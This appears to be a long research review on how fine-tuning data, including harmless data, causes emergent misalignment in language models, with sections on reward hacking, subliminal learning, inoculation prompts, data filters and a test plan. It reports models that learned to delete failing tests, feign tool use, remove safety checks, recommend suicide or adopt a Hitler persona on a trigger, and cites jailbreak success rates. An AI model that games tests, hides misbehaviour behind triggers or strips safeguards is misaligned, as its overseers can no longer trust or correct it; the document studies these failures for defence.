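Most experiments use wrong answers that a language model wrote on request. The OpenAI researchers also trained GPT-4o on real mistakes, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software projects and 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions. Within 5 to 10 updates, the models began to give misaligned answers, but they also became incoherent. Among versions with little incoherence, the misalignment rate was below 1% for every dataset.

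Correct human-written data had nearly the same effect as flawed data. After training on ordinary Python functions, one model suggested politely asking a neighbour to stay off the lawn, then putting up a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, so the researchers think this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment. They suspect it comes from training a model on text unlike its own. Models trained on human answers that GPT-4o had lightly rewritten were less incoherent and less misaligned.

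This is one of the closer tests of the referee's scenario, and its result is fairly reassuring for a company whose staff make honest mistakes. However, the researchers don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data. They also didn't test for conditional misalignment, so a model trained on the vulnerable functions might still misbehave when a question looks like a request for code.

### Reward hacking

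In reinforcement learning, a model can produce its own flawed data. Suppose a developer rewards a model for code that passes automated tests. If the model can edit the tests, it may learn to delete the ones it fails. The grader then reinforces this behaviour, although nobody wrote an example of it.

OpenAI trained a model of this kind, from the o3-mini family, on programming problems with a grader that did not detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, the model was trying to cheat about 80% of the time. A comparison model trained with a stricter grader almost never did. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial examples of cheating on tests.

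Neither cheating model gave any misaligned answers on OpenAI's main test, but both became more deceptive. They were more likely than their comparison models to answer confidently when a question required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal such as running more efficiently. The GPT-4o model also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, but the o3-mini model did not.

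The score of 0% is partly due to a narrow definition of misalignment. OpenAI counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so pretending to have used a tool didn't count. Betley and colleagues told the *Nature* referee that this experiment showed "a form of emergent misalignment" in a setting close to real life. That is a generous reading, and elsewhere in the same reply they acknowledged that the misalignment was not broad.

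Taylor and colleagues did find broader effects. Their 2025 paper *School of Reward Hacks*, which Schreiber and Goldstein cite, found that training on reward hacking can cause emergent misalignment even when the examples contain nothing harmful. The effect was weak or absent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and stronger in larger models. The OpenAI experiment with GPT-4o also used prewritten examples of cheating, so the choice between such examples and reinforcement learning doesn't explain the different results. The kinds of cheating and the tests for misalignment may matter more.

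In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking led to emergent misalignment in the company's production reinforcement learning, a setting much closer to how companies build commercial models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training on human feedback left one model misaligned only in some contexts, the same pattern they found when they diluted insecure code. A developer could therefore cause misalignment, train on ordinary conversations and then find no sign of it on a standard test.

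Flawed data can also come from a model's conversations with users. Hu and colleagues simulated users who talked to an assistant and gave it feedback, then trained the assistant on the resulting conversations. When 10% of the simulated users rewarded unethical answers, the assistant became significantly less honest. Real users may behave differently, but a company that trains a model on user feedback can't easily tell which users to ignore.

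### Correct answers with unexpected effects

Some datasets cause misbehaviour even though every answer in them is appropriate. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small Llama and Qwen models on advice that is good in one setting and bad in another. For example, it is sensible for a scientist to keep research data so that others can check the results, but an app developer who keeps users' personal data may violate their privacy. The researchers made 1,000 training examples for each of three subjects and removed the few that a language model judged to be misaligned.

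| Test subject | Harmless training data | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Choosing farm animals by sex | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | Keeping and sharing research data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety (Qwen) | Risky acts by animals and soldiers | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety (Llama) | Risky acts by animals and soldiers | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

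The damage mostly stayed within the related subject. No model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions more than 2% of the time, so testing with only those questions would have missed the problem. Bakman and colleagues traced this pattern to similar internal representations. The model represents a question about app data much like a question about research data, so training shifts its activations for both in the same way.

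The researchers had written the test questions to resemble the training questions, which probably inflated the rates. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates, but they remained well above those of the original models. The researchers also report the effect in Dolly, an existing dataset that nobody designed for this purpose.

Training a model on harmless opinions can affect its answers on other subjects. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes a model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences. Of the model's 918 coherent answers to the standard questions, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. This is close to some published rates for models trained on insecure code, so a rate of a few percent does not reliably show that the training data was malicious.

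Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that leaned either right or left. The models' answers shifted in the same direction on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and slightly on choices such as where to go on holiday. When asked open questions about social groups, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model gave none. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, but not as far.

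The right-leaning model evidently became more willing to express extreme views of either kind when a prompt encouraged them, so ideology doesn't explain all of the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for extremity rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invited hard-left views and from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that invited hard-right views. The shift towards the right is clearer in a multiple-choice test, which didn't rely on a language model as judge.

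Graham and colleagues also tried data that a business might use. They trained GPT-4.1 on 50 pieces of marketing copy for food supplements, in which every health claim had some research behind it. The score for how firmly the model challenged users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The problem was the dataset's selective emphasis and persuasive tone, so a fact-checker would have approved it.

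A model may also infer an identity from facts that are harmless on their own. Graham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training on outdated bird names changed the identity a model seemed to adopt. In a related experiment, described by Dubiński and colleagues, the training data mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched details of Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. GPT-4.1 then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, but only when a prompt used the same unusual formatting as the 90 questions. Someone had to choose those 90 facts, so this is better evidence of what an attacker could do than of a likely accident. Outdated names are a more plausible accident, since any company might train on old reference books.

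### Traits passed on by a teacher model

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. As Askin and colleagues describe it, a teacher that loved owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls. Students also inherited misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning, even after the researchers filtered the data to remove signs of it.

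The text can carry a trait because the teacher's preferences slightly change which tokens it chooses. Suppose an ordinary model would continue a sequence with 417 10% of the time, and the owl-loving teacher does so 12% of the time. A reader would see nothing wrong with 417, but training on the text moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student began with the same weights as the teacher, the easiest way to match many such small differences may be to adopt the preference that caused them. Askin and colleagues cite evidence that the transfer comes from a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would choose differently.

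They also tested a method in which the student never trains on the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given each token. A typical training signal for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.1, the signal is about 0.69 and training makes the token more likely.

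Misalignment passed to the student in this way too, and more strongly than when the student trained on the teacher's answers. The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks were most affected. The student generated all of the data and the fault was in the teacher, so inspecting the data would not be enough to find the fault.

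In these experiments the teacher and student started as the same model, so the results may not apply when a company trains its model on the output of a competitor's. The original effect can also be hard to reproduce. For their study of narrow training, Minder and colleagues used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, because it was the only open model that reliably showed its intended trait.

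### Possible cases in real systems

OpenAI found one case in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It used this model for internal evaluations and had trained it to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and instructions for self-harm. The model scored 7% for misalignment before any of the experiments on flawed data. In about half of the misaligned answers, it recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. The researchers had not known about this behaviour and think it probably spread from the training on harmful requests.

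Further fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the model's misalignment score to as much as three times its original level. Most of the bad answers were still of the same few kinds, so the training seems to have strengthened an existing fault without creating a general one. OpenAI had removed the refusals on purpose, but nobody had intended the model to suggest suicide to people who hadn't mentioned it.

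The best-known possible case in a public product is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" in posts in 2025. Another *Nature* referee, who recommended publication, saw a striking similarity to the insecure-code models and suggested that emergent misalignment might now have occurred outside the laboratory. The referee offered no evidence about Grok's training data, so this is conjecture.

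Similar outbursts could come from a system prompt, from training, or from both. Dubiński and colleagues gave several versions of GPT-4.1 a system prompt that encouraged them to offend politically correct people. This prompt produced high rates of misaligned answers in models that had been trained on insecure code under a malicious system prompt, but not in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. Giving different versions of Grok the same prompt could show whether its training was partly responsible.

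## Safeguards tried against unintended damage

Developers can screen the data before fine-tuning, change what the model learns from it during fine-tuning, or repair and test the model afterwards. Some safeguards look for harmful content, which an attacker's data might contain but a careful firm's support transcripts would not. Others measure or limit the data's effect on the model, so they can work whether or not anyone meant harm.

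### Screening data by its content

OpenAI has screened customers' fine-tuning files with a moderation classifier that looks for harmful text. This may stop a customer who uploads bomb-making instructions, but benign data contains little for it to flag. The classifier Llama Guard flagged only 0.6% of a cleaned Alpaca sample, and OpenAI's screening passed the insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned.

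Filtering the data with a stricter judge may not help much. Reddy and colleagues had a language model score the safety of all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, using a rubric under which even financial advice without a disclaimer lost points. They removed the worst-scoring 20%, trained a small Qwen model on the rest, and attacked it with GCG, which searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The attack succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model trained on all the data.

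### Screening data by its effect

Spam researchers tried a different kind of screening in 2008. Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) as a defence against their own dictionary attack. To test an email $Q$, the filter's owner draws 20 emails for training and another 50 for checking. The owner trains the filter on the 20 emails, once with $Q$ added and once without it, and compares the results on the other 50. After five such draws, the average loss is

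$$I(Q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[c_i(T_i) - c_i(T_i \cup \{Q\})\right]$$

Here $T_i$ is the training sample in draw $i$, and $c_i$ is the number of legitimate emails in the checking sample that the filter classifies correctly. In this invented example, each checking sample has 25 legitimate emails:

| Training emails | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
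| The 20 alone | 22 | 24 | 23 | 25 | 21 | |
| With a dictionary attack email | 15 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 7.2 |
| With an ordinary spam email | 21 | 24 | 21 | 23 | 21 | 1.0 |

In the experiment, every dictionary attack email reduced the number of correct classifications by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff anywhere between those figures would have caught every attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam, though the test was small and preliminary.

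RONI ignores who sent an email and why. While testing it, Barreno and colleagues found that some ordinary emails seemed to harm SpamBayes. But RONI can detect only damage that shows up in the checking sample. It failed against the focused attack, which blocks one future email and may barely affect the others. Similarly, a firm that tested each support transcript's effect only on other support questions would not notice if its model stopped refusing harmful requests.

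RONI would also be far too slow for a large language model. Testing all of Tulu 3 this way would take about 4.7 million training runs, even if the developer reused the comparison runs. Modern filters therefore estimate each example's effect without retraining the model.

Reddy and colleagues did this by comparing the gradients of each Tulu 3 example with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, then removing the 20% of examples that were most similar. To save time, they used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and calculated gradients for its last four blocks of layers. Processing the whole collection took about an hour on eight high-end chips. The table shows how often the GCG attack succeeded against models trained on each version of the data, averaged over three runs.

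| Model | All data | Filtered by the language-model judge | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter reduced the GCG attack's success rate by 15% to 22% in relative terms, and the models kept most of their general ability. The attack still succeeded at least 30% of the time. GCG requires access to a model's weights, so these rates don't measure how often the models would answer an ordinary user's harmful request.

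*DataShield* scores examples by how far they would shift a model towards compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca, its filter cut the rate of unsafe answers to direct requests from 61.75% to 32.5%. The weakest of four rival filters removed just as much data but lowered the rate only to 58.25%, so the improvement must depend mainly on which examples a filter removes.

These filters need samples of the harm the developer wants to avoid, but not a description of an attacker. They may miss harms the samples don't cover. For example, a filter built to protect refusals might not protect a model's judgement about privacy.

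### Adding safety examples

Another approach is to keep all the data and add examples of safe behavior. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them harmful requests paired with refusals, into 20,000 examples from Alpaca. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The researchers put the useful amount at about 3% of the data and found no loss of general ability.

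Too many safety examples caused false refusals. A model trained on 2,000 of them responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. Models trained to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models trained to refuse requests phrased as instructions.

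Bianchi and colleagues showed that a few safety examples can teach a model to refuse, but they started with models that had no safety training, so their results don't show that the same number would preserve existing refusals. Qi and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to that question because they added safety examples while fine-tuning already aligned models on Alpaca, which reduced the damage.

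The choice of good examples seems to matter when defending against emergent misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences in 2026 and found that the best was to mix general instruction data into the fine-tuning data, selecting examples that an aligned model would be likely to write and a misaligned one would not.

But adding good data can also hide the damage. Diluted insecure code, for example, caused misbehaviour mainly under a coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found the same conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, after diluting bad security advice. The cue there was a request to explain the answer to "a complete beginner".

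Misalignment under the coding prompt, averaged over the eight standard questions, rose with the share of insecure code. On some individual questions, though, it peaked at an intermediate share, so more dilution did not always help. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the difference was too large to be chance. A developer who tests only one or two questions could therefore conclude that a change in the mixture had helped when it had made the model more misaligned overall.

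### Limiting changes to the model

Developers can also restrict how training changes the model. DataShield's survey of earlier work includes methods that freeze the weights most important for safety, methods that restore those weights afterwards and methods that apply a constraint throughout training. A common constraint adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

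The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ have moved from the original model's probabilities $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and answers it otherwise. The divergence over these two outcomes is about 0.02 if training lowers the refusal rate to 90%, and about 0.74 if training lowers it to 38%.

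This penalty directly protects refusals only if the developer calculates it on harmful requests. If the developer uses only the support transcripts, a change in how the model answers the smuggling question adds nothing to the loss. A strong penalty may still help by keeping all of the model's behaviour close to the original, but it can also stop the model from learning the new task.

Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty and a method that steers the model's activations with an "evil" persona direction during training. Neither worked as well as their selected instruction data, and Dubiński and colleagues say that companies don't commonly use either method in production. In Nadaf's 2026 experiment, removing the persona subspace during training eliminated misaligned answers but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

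These constraints can be used even when there is no attacker, but, like added safety examples, they depend on whoever runs the training to apply them. They are therefore better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping attacks on open models, where an attacker who controls the training can leave them out.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed answers in the training data but adds an instruction that asks for the flaw. The developer removes the instruction before people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

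In a test on emergent misalignment, adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code data greatly reduced misaligned answers to other questions, although the model still learned to write insecure code. The same prompt also reduced misaligned answers when the training data contained examples of reward hacking or harmless but unusual opinions about art and music.

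Calling a model evil in an instruction during training makes it behave better afterwards. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the flawed answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Suppose a model gives a token in an insecure answer a probability $p$ of 0.05 without the instruction and 0.8 with it. The size of the gradient for that token's output score, $1-p$, falls from 0.95 to 0.2.

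The teaching control in the insecure-code study worked in much the same way, because a request for vulnerable code makes an insecure answer unsurprising. Tan and colleagues conclude that the teaching request was a kind of inoculation. The main difference is that the teaching requests varied in wording and gave an innocent reason, while an inoculation prompt is usually one fixed instruction and need not be innocent.

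The instruction has to describe the problem. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt mentioning subtle errors in the code worked as an inoculation, while a very similar prompt that left out the errors did not. They also taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and Bob with Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still learn the useful part of flawed data. They trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by passing only the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. They think it still learned to follow instructions and write proper code without adopting the cheating.

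In four of five comparisons, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was the Qwen model, where no prompt brought out any cheating but inoculation still worked. This is some evidence against the idea that inoculation works by making the answers less surprising, though a prompt might raise the probability of cheating without producing any in a small sample. Wording also mattered on a task about flattering users, where changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

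Inoculation's biggest limitation against accidental damage is that the developer must know about the flaw to ask for it. A team that has overlooked the security holes in its code wouldn't think to write an instruction about them. The general "evil" prompt might help, because it worked on three different datasets. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculating clean data did no significant harm to the main task, although one model became worse at following instructions. But accurate support transcripts contain no flaw to ask for, so inoculation has no obvious use when training on them makes a model refuse less.

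According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that the method cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude.

### Prompts that undo the inoculation

A model trained with an inoculation prompt may learn to misbehave whenever it gets a similar prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil" prompt. The models then gave misaligned answers under several system prompts, including harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The rate reached 31% with some prompts. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

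The researchers also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona by training it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time, while nine of the ten inoculated models rarely or never did. Restoring the instruction raised the inoculated models' rate to nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the persona in some of them. Results varied greatly between training runs, and a model inoculated with a different prompt adopted the persona only when given close paraphrases of that prompt.

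More recent work has found similar triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token to mark unsafe material at an earlier stage of training. Every tested prompt containing the token increased misalignment, and telling the model that the token did not apply often failed to prevent it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when its activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Activation similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than text similarity did, so it might help developers choose which prompts to test.

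The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions incorrectly, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they tested the model with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if Qwen had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, which may partly explain Anthropic's better results.

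Including written reasoning in the training data may also help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the restored prompt was 18.4% after training on answers Qwen wrote without reasoning. It was 3.1% when Qwen reasoned before answering and the training data included that reasoning. But the rate was still only 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the answers, so most of the improvement didn't depend on having the reasoning in the training data.

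*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair: training an inoculated model to keep giving its normal answers when the inoculation prompt returns. The developer knows that prompt, but a team with an accidental flaw in its data has no list of triggers to train against.

### Further alignment training

The obvious way to repair a misaligned model is to train it on good answers. Dubiński and colleagues report that researchers at OpenAI restored one in 2025 with a small amount of benign data. This repair doesn't depend on how the damage happened, and a developer can attempt it without finding the flawed examples.

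Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that they had trained on insecure code and trained them further on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, using three random seeds. More examples led to less misalignment. After 10,000, the models showed almost no misalignment on the eight standard questions, and one that the researchers examined in detail gave misaligned answers about 0.1% of the time. Its score on a test of truthfulness was also close to the original model's.

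When the system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about 10 out of 2,400 (eight questions, three seeds, 100 answers per question per seed). The misaligned answers came from two of the questions. Dubiński and colleagues call the misalignment on those two substantial, but if they accounted for the whole rate, they would average only about 1.6%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so some damage probably remained, but very little.

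This result is much better than the 22.3% for GPT-4o under the same prompt after training on a mixture with 20% insecure code. That mixture had four good conversations for each insecure example, while the models trained on good data afterward were given fewer than two. Training on good data last may therefore work better than mixing it in, although the experiments also used different training settings.

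The pattern was similar in GPT-4.1, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 some misalignment remained even after about 43,000 good examples. Further training can also fail to correct misalignment on whole kinds of task. When MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a reward-hacking model on human feedback, misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

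### A test plan for a fine-tuned model

Since each of these safeguards can leave some damage, a developer needs to test every new model. Suppose a software company fine-tunes a chat model on 5,000 support transcripts. In some of them, staff told customers to switch off their firewalls, and nobody noticed. The company could test the model as follows:

1. **Baseline.** Run every test on the original model, with the same system prompt, sampling settings and judge as for the new one.
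2. **Matched control run.** Have another trusted model answer the same 5,000 customer requests, check a sample of its answers, and train a second model on them with identical settings. Train each version with three random seeds, since chance alone can move refusal rates by several points.
3. **Harmful requests.** Ask each model several hundred harmful questions and read some of the answers by hand to check the judge. Include harmless questions that sound dangerous, to catch false refusals.
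4. **Open questions.** Ask the eight standard questions 100 times each, and add tests for deception and other behaviours that those questions can miss.
5. **Prompts resembling the training data.** Repeat the open questions in the format of a support ticket, then with the company's product names and with mentions of computer security. If the training data used a system prompt, try that prompt, paraphrases of it and its opposite.

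The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Test | Original model | Control models | Models trained on the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 2% | 11% | 14% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Misaligned answers to open questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misaligned answers in support-ticket format | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The control models also lost many of their refusals, so bad advice from staff can't be the main cause. The company could add safety examples or lower the learning rate, then test again. In the last row, by contrast, only the models trained on the transcripts misbehaved. This suggests that something in the staff's answers caused the problem, and the company should look for flawed advice before trying to fix the models with more training. The control isn't perfect, since the two sets of answers differ in style as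 well as quality.

The company also needs enough answers to detect rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ each time, the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For the 0.41% rate that remained in GPT-4o, this is about 730 answers. A test with 100 would miss the problem about two times in three. Even thousands of answers won't reveal the problem if none of the prompts contains the cue that triggers it, so the company should search its transcripts for recurring formats, topics and phrases and build test prompts from them. It should repeat the whole plan whenever it changes the data, the training settings or the original model.

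## Whether causative attack and poisoning fit data without a poisoner

A firm can run a test plan like this one without knowing whether anyone meant to damage its model. Using the terms "causative attack" and "poisoning" seems to require that knowledge, because the researchers who defined them had an adversary in mind. Suppose the support firm's harmless transcripts made its model willing to answer the smuggling question. The damage came through the training data, as in a causative attack, but the firm didn't mean to weaken the model and didn't know that it had.

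### The transcripts on the three axes

The influence axis fits the incident best. The transcripts changed what the model learned, so the incident is causative, not exploratory. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described this axis as a capability of the attacker, and the firm had far more of that capability than a typical spammer because it chose every example. They doubted that a learner could learn anything useful if an attacker had arbitrary control over all its data. The firm had that control, but its model still learned to handle refunds because the firm was trying to teach it to do so.

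The term "integrity attack" fits loosely. An engineer can treat a chat model as a filter that blocks a request by refusing and lets it through by answering, which makes the smuggling answer a false negative. But Barreno and colleagues define integrity attacks as ones that compromise the system's assets, as when a virus gets past a scanner and takes over the computer behind it. A smuggling guide helps a customer break the law but leaves the firm's own systems intact.

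A newer category describes this outcome better. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. For generative AI, they added "misuse enablement" to the usual violations of availability, integrity and privacy. It means getting around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, which is the effect of losing refusals. However, their main definition requires an attacker who does this deliberately. Their glossary entry doesn't say that it must be deliberate, so it would cover the firm more easily.

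Specificity can apply without an attacker if it describes how the defender's losses are distributed, but not if it depends on the attacker's intention. Barreno and colleagues explain it in both ways. In terms of losses, a targeted attack concentrates them on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate one spreads them over many. An engineer could therefore check whether the model now answers only smuggling questions or many kinds of harmful request.

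The two versions can classify the same attack differently. If a saboteur wanted only the smuggling answer but weakened every refusal by mistake, the attack would be targeted in its aim but indiscriminate in its result.

### Harmless requests with harmful answers

Emergent misalignment fits the security violation axis less well than lost refusals do, because the harm first appears in the model's answer. For example, when a user tells a model trained on insecure code that they have had enough of their husband, a filter should let the message through.

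| | Model refuses | Model does what the user asked | Model adds harm that nobody requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Correct | False negative (integrity) | No category |
| Harmless request | False positive (availability) | Correct | No category |

The model has no filter on its own answers. Treating it as if it had one would make recommending a hitman count as a false negative, but it would also make every bad answer an integrity violation, including an arithmetic mistake.

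Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation more broadly, as an attacker forcing a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce output that serves the attacker's objective. The hitman answer is bad performance by an assistant, but if a careless team trained the model, there was no attacker whose objective the answer could serve.

The "Misaligned Outputs" entry in the NIST taxonomy leads to a section on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. The attacker might make a chatbot summarise a source falsely or recommend a fraudulent product. The planted text causes these outputs without changing the model's weights, so the entry doesn't cover safety lost through fine-tuning.

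*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a guide from Microsoft and Harvard University, defines "integrity" differently, as assurance that only authorised parties can modify a machine learning system. By this definition, neither the support firm nor the careless coding team violated integrity, since each had the right to train its own model.

Both groups of failures are easier to describe as failures of safety. Siva Kumar and colleagues say that unintended failures compromise the "safety of the system". Earlier, in 2004, Avižienis and colleagues listed safety and integrity as separate attributes of a dependable system. They associated security with confidentiality, availability and integrity, so a system could be secure in their sense and still be unsafe.

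### The causative game without an attacker

To describe the firm's accident, the game that Barreno and colleagues used to model causative attacks has to lose both of the attacker's procedures. A fixed source of data replaces $A_T$, which determined the training distribution, and users' ordinary requests replace $A_E$, which determined the later data:

1. The firm chooses a fine-tuning procedure $H$ and a source of transcripts.
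2. The source has a fixed distribution $P_T$, which supplies the training set $X$.
3. Fine-tuning produces a model, $f = H(X)$.
4. Users' requests have a distribution $P_E$, which supplies the evaluation set $E$.
5. The firm adds up the cost of the model's answers on $E$.

Barreno and colleagues had already modelled training in this way. In their exploratory game, the training data comes from a fixed and possibly unknown distribution, and the attacker acts only after training. A smuggler who discovers that the firm's model has stopped refusing is therefore making an exploratory attack on a model that ordinary training weakened. With emergent misalignment, there may be no attacker at any stage, because an ordinary user can receive the harmful answer.

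After these changes, the data still shape the model, which in turn causes harm, and the stationarity assumption still fails. An attacker would break it on purpose, but in the firm's case it fails because customers sometimes ask about things that never appear in support transcripts.

The support staff and the firm do not have opposed interests, as an attacker and a defender would. The staff gain nothing when the model explains smuggling, and the firm that chose their transcripts bears the loss.

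When the damage is accidental, there is also no attacker to adapt to a defence. Barreno and colleagues describe a repeated version of the game in which both players know what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose the firm starts removing transcripts with numbered lists, which did a lot of damage in tests by He and colleagues. A saboteur could switch to arithmetic, which also did damage. Honest staff have no reason to change how they write, so the filter should keep working until the firm's business changes.

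A detector can learn the wrong features with or without an attacker, as two cases from intrusion detection show. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack by Newsome and colleagues in which the attacker adds an irrelevant feature to every malicious sample in a virus detector's training data, so that the detector learns to require that feature. The attacker then leaves it out of the real virus. Barreno and colleagues also cite Mahoney and Chan's work on a standard set of test traffic, in which accidental artefacts could lead a detector to use the wrong features to separate normal from hostile traffic. The learning error is much the same in both cases, but only in the first is there an attacker who knows which feature to leave out.

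### What worst-case guarantees cover

A guarantee against an attacker can also cover accidents. Let $J(H, P_T)$ be the expected cost when procedure $H$ trains on data from $P_T$, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of training distributions that an attacker could produce. If the later requests are the same, then for every $P_T$ in $\mathcal{P}$,

$$J(H, P_T) \le \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(H, P)$$

An accident can do no more damage than the worst attack possible with the same access. This guarantee applies only if the accident lies within $\mathcal{P}$, and it is useful only if the right-hand side includes the harm the firm cares about.

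Kearns and Li's limit on malicious errors depends on the share of corrupted examples. To apply it to the transcripts, the firm would have to decide what counts as corrupted.

If a corrupted example is one with a wrong answer, the share of corrupted examples is zero. The theory then doesn't predict any harm, but its guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data, and the smuggling question isn't one of them. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees examples of both classes. The transcripts contain only requests that the model should answer, so a model that never refuses anything fits them perfectly.

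If we instead count every example that weakens refusals as corrupted, the share could be close to 100%, since *DataShield* describes the loss of safety as cumulative. That is far beyond the limit, so the theory's guarantee would not apply. Yet many models in these experiments lost only some of their refusals. The firm therefore can't predict the damage by counting corrupted examples.

Results on random errors don't help either. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* notes that many efficient learning algorithms can be modified to cope with random label noise, but the transcripts contain no wrong labels.

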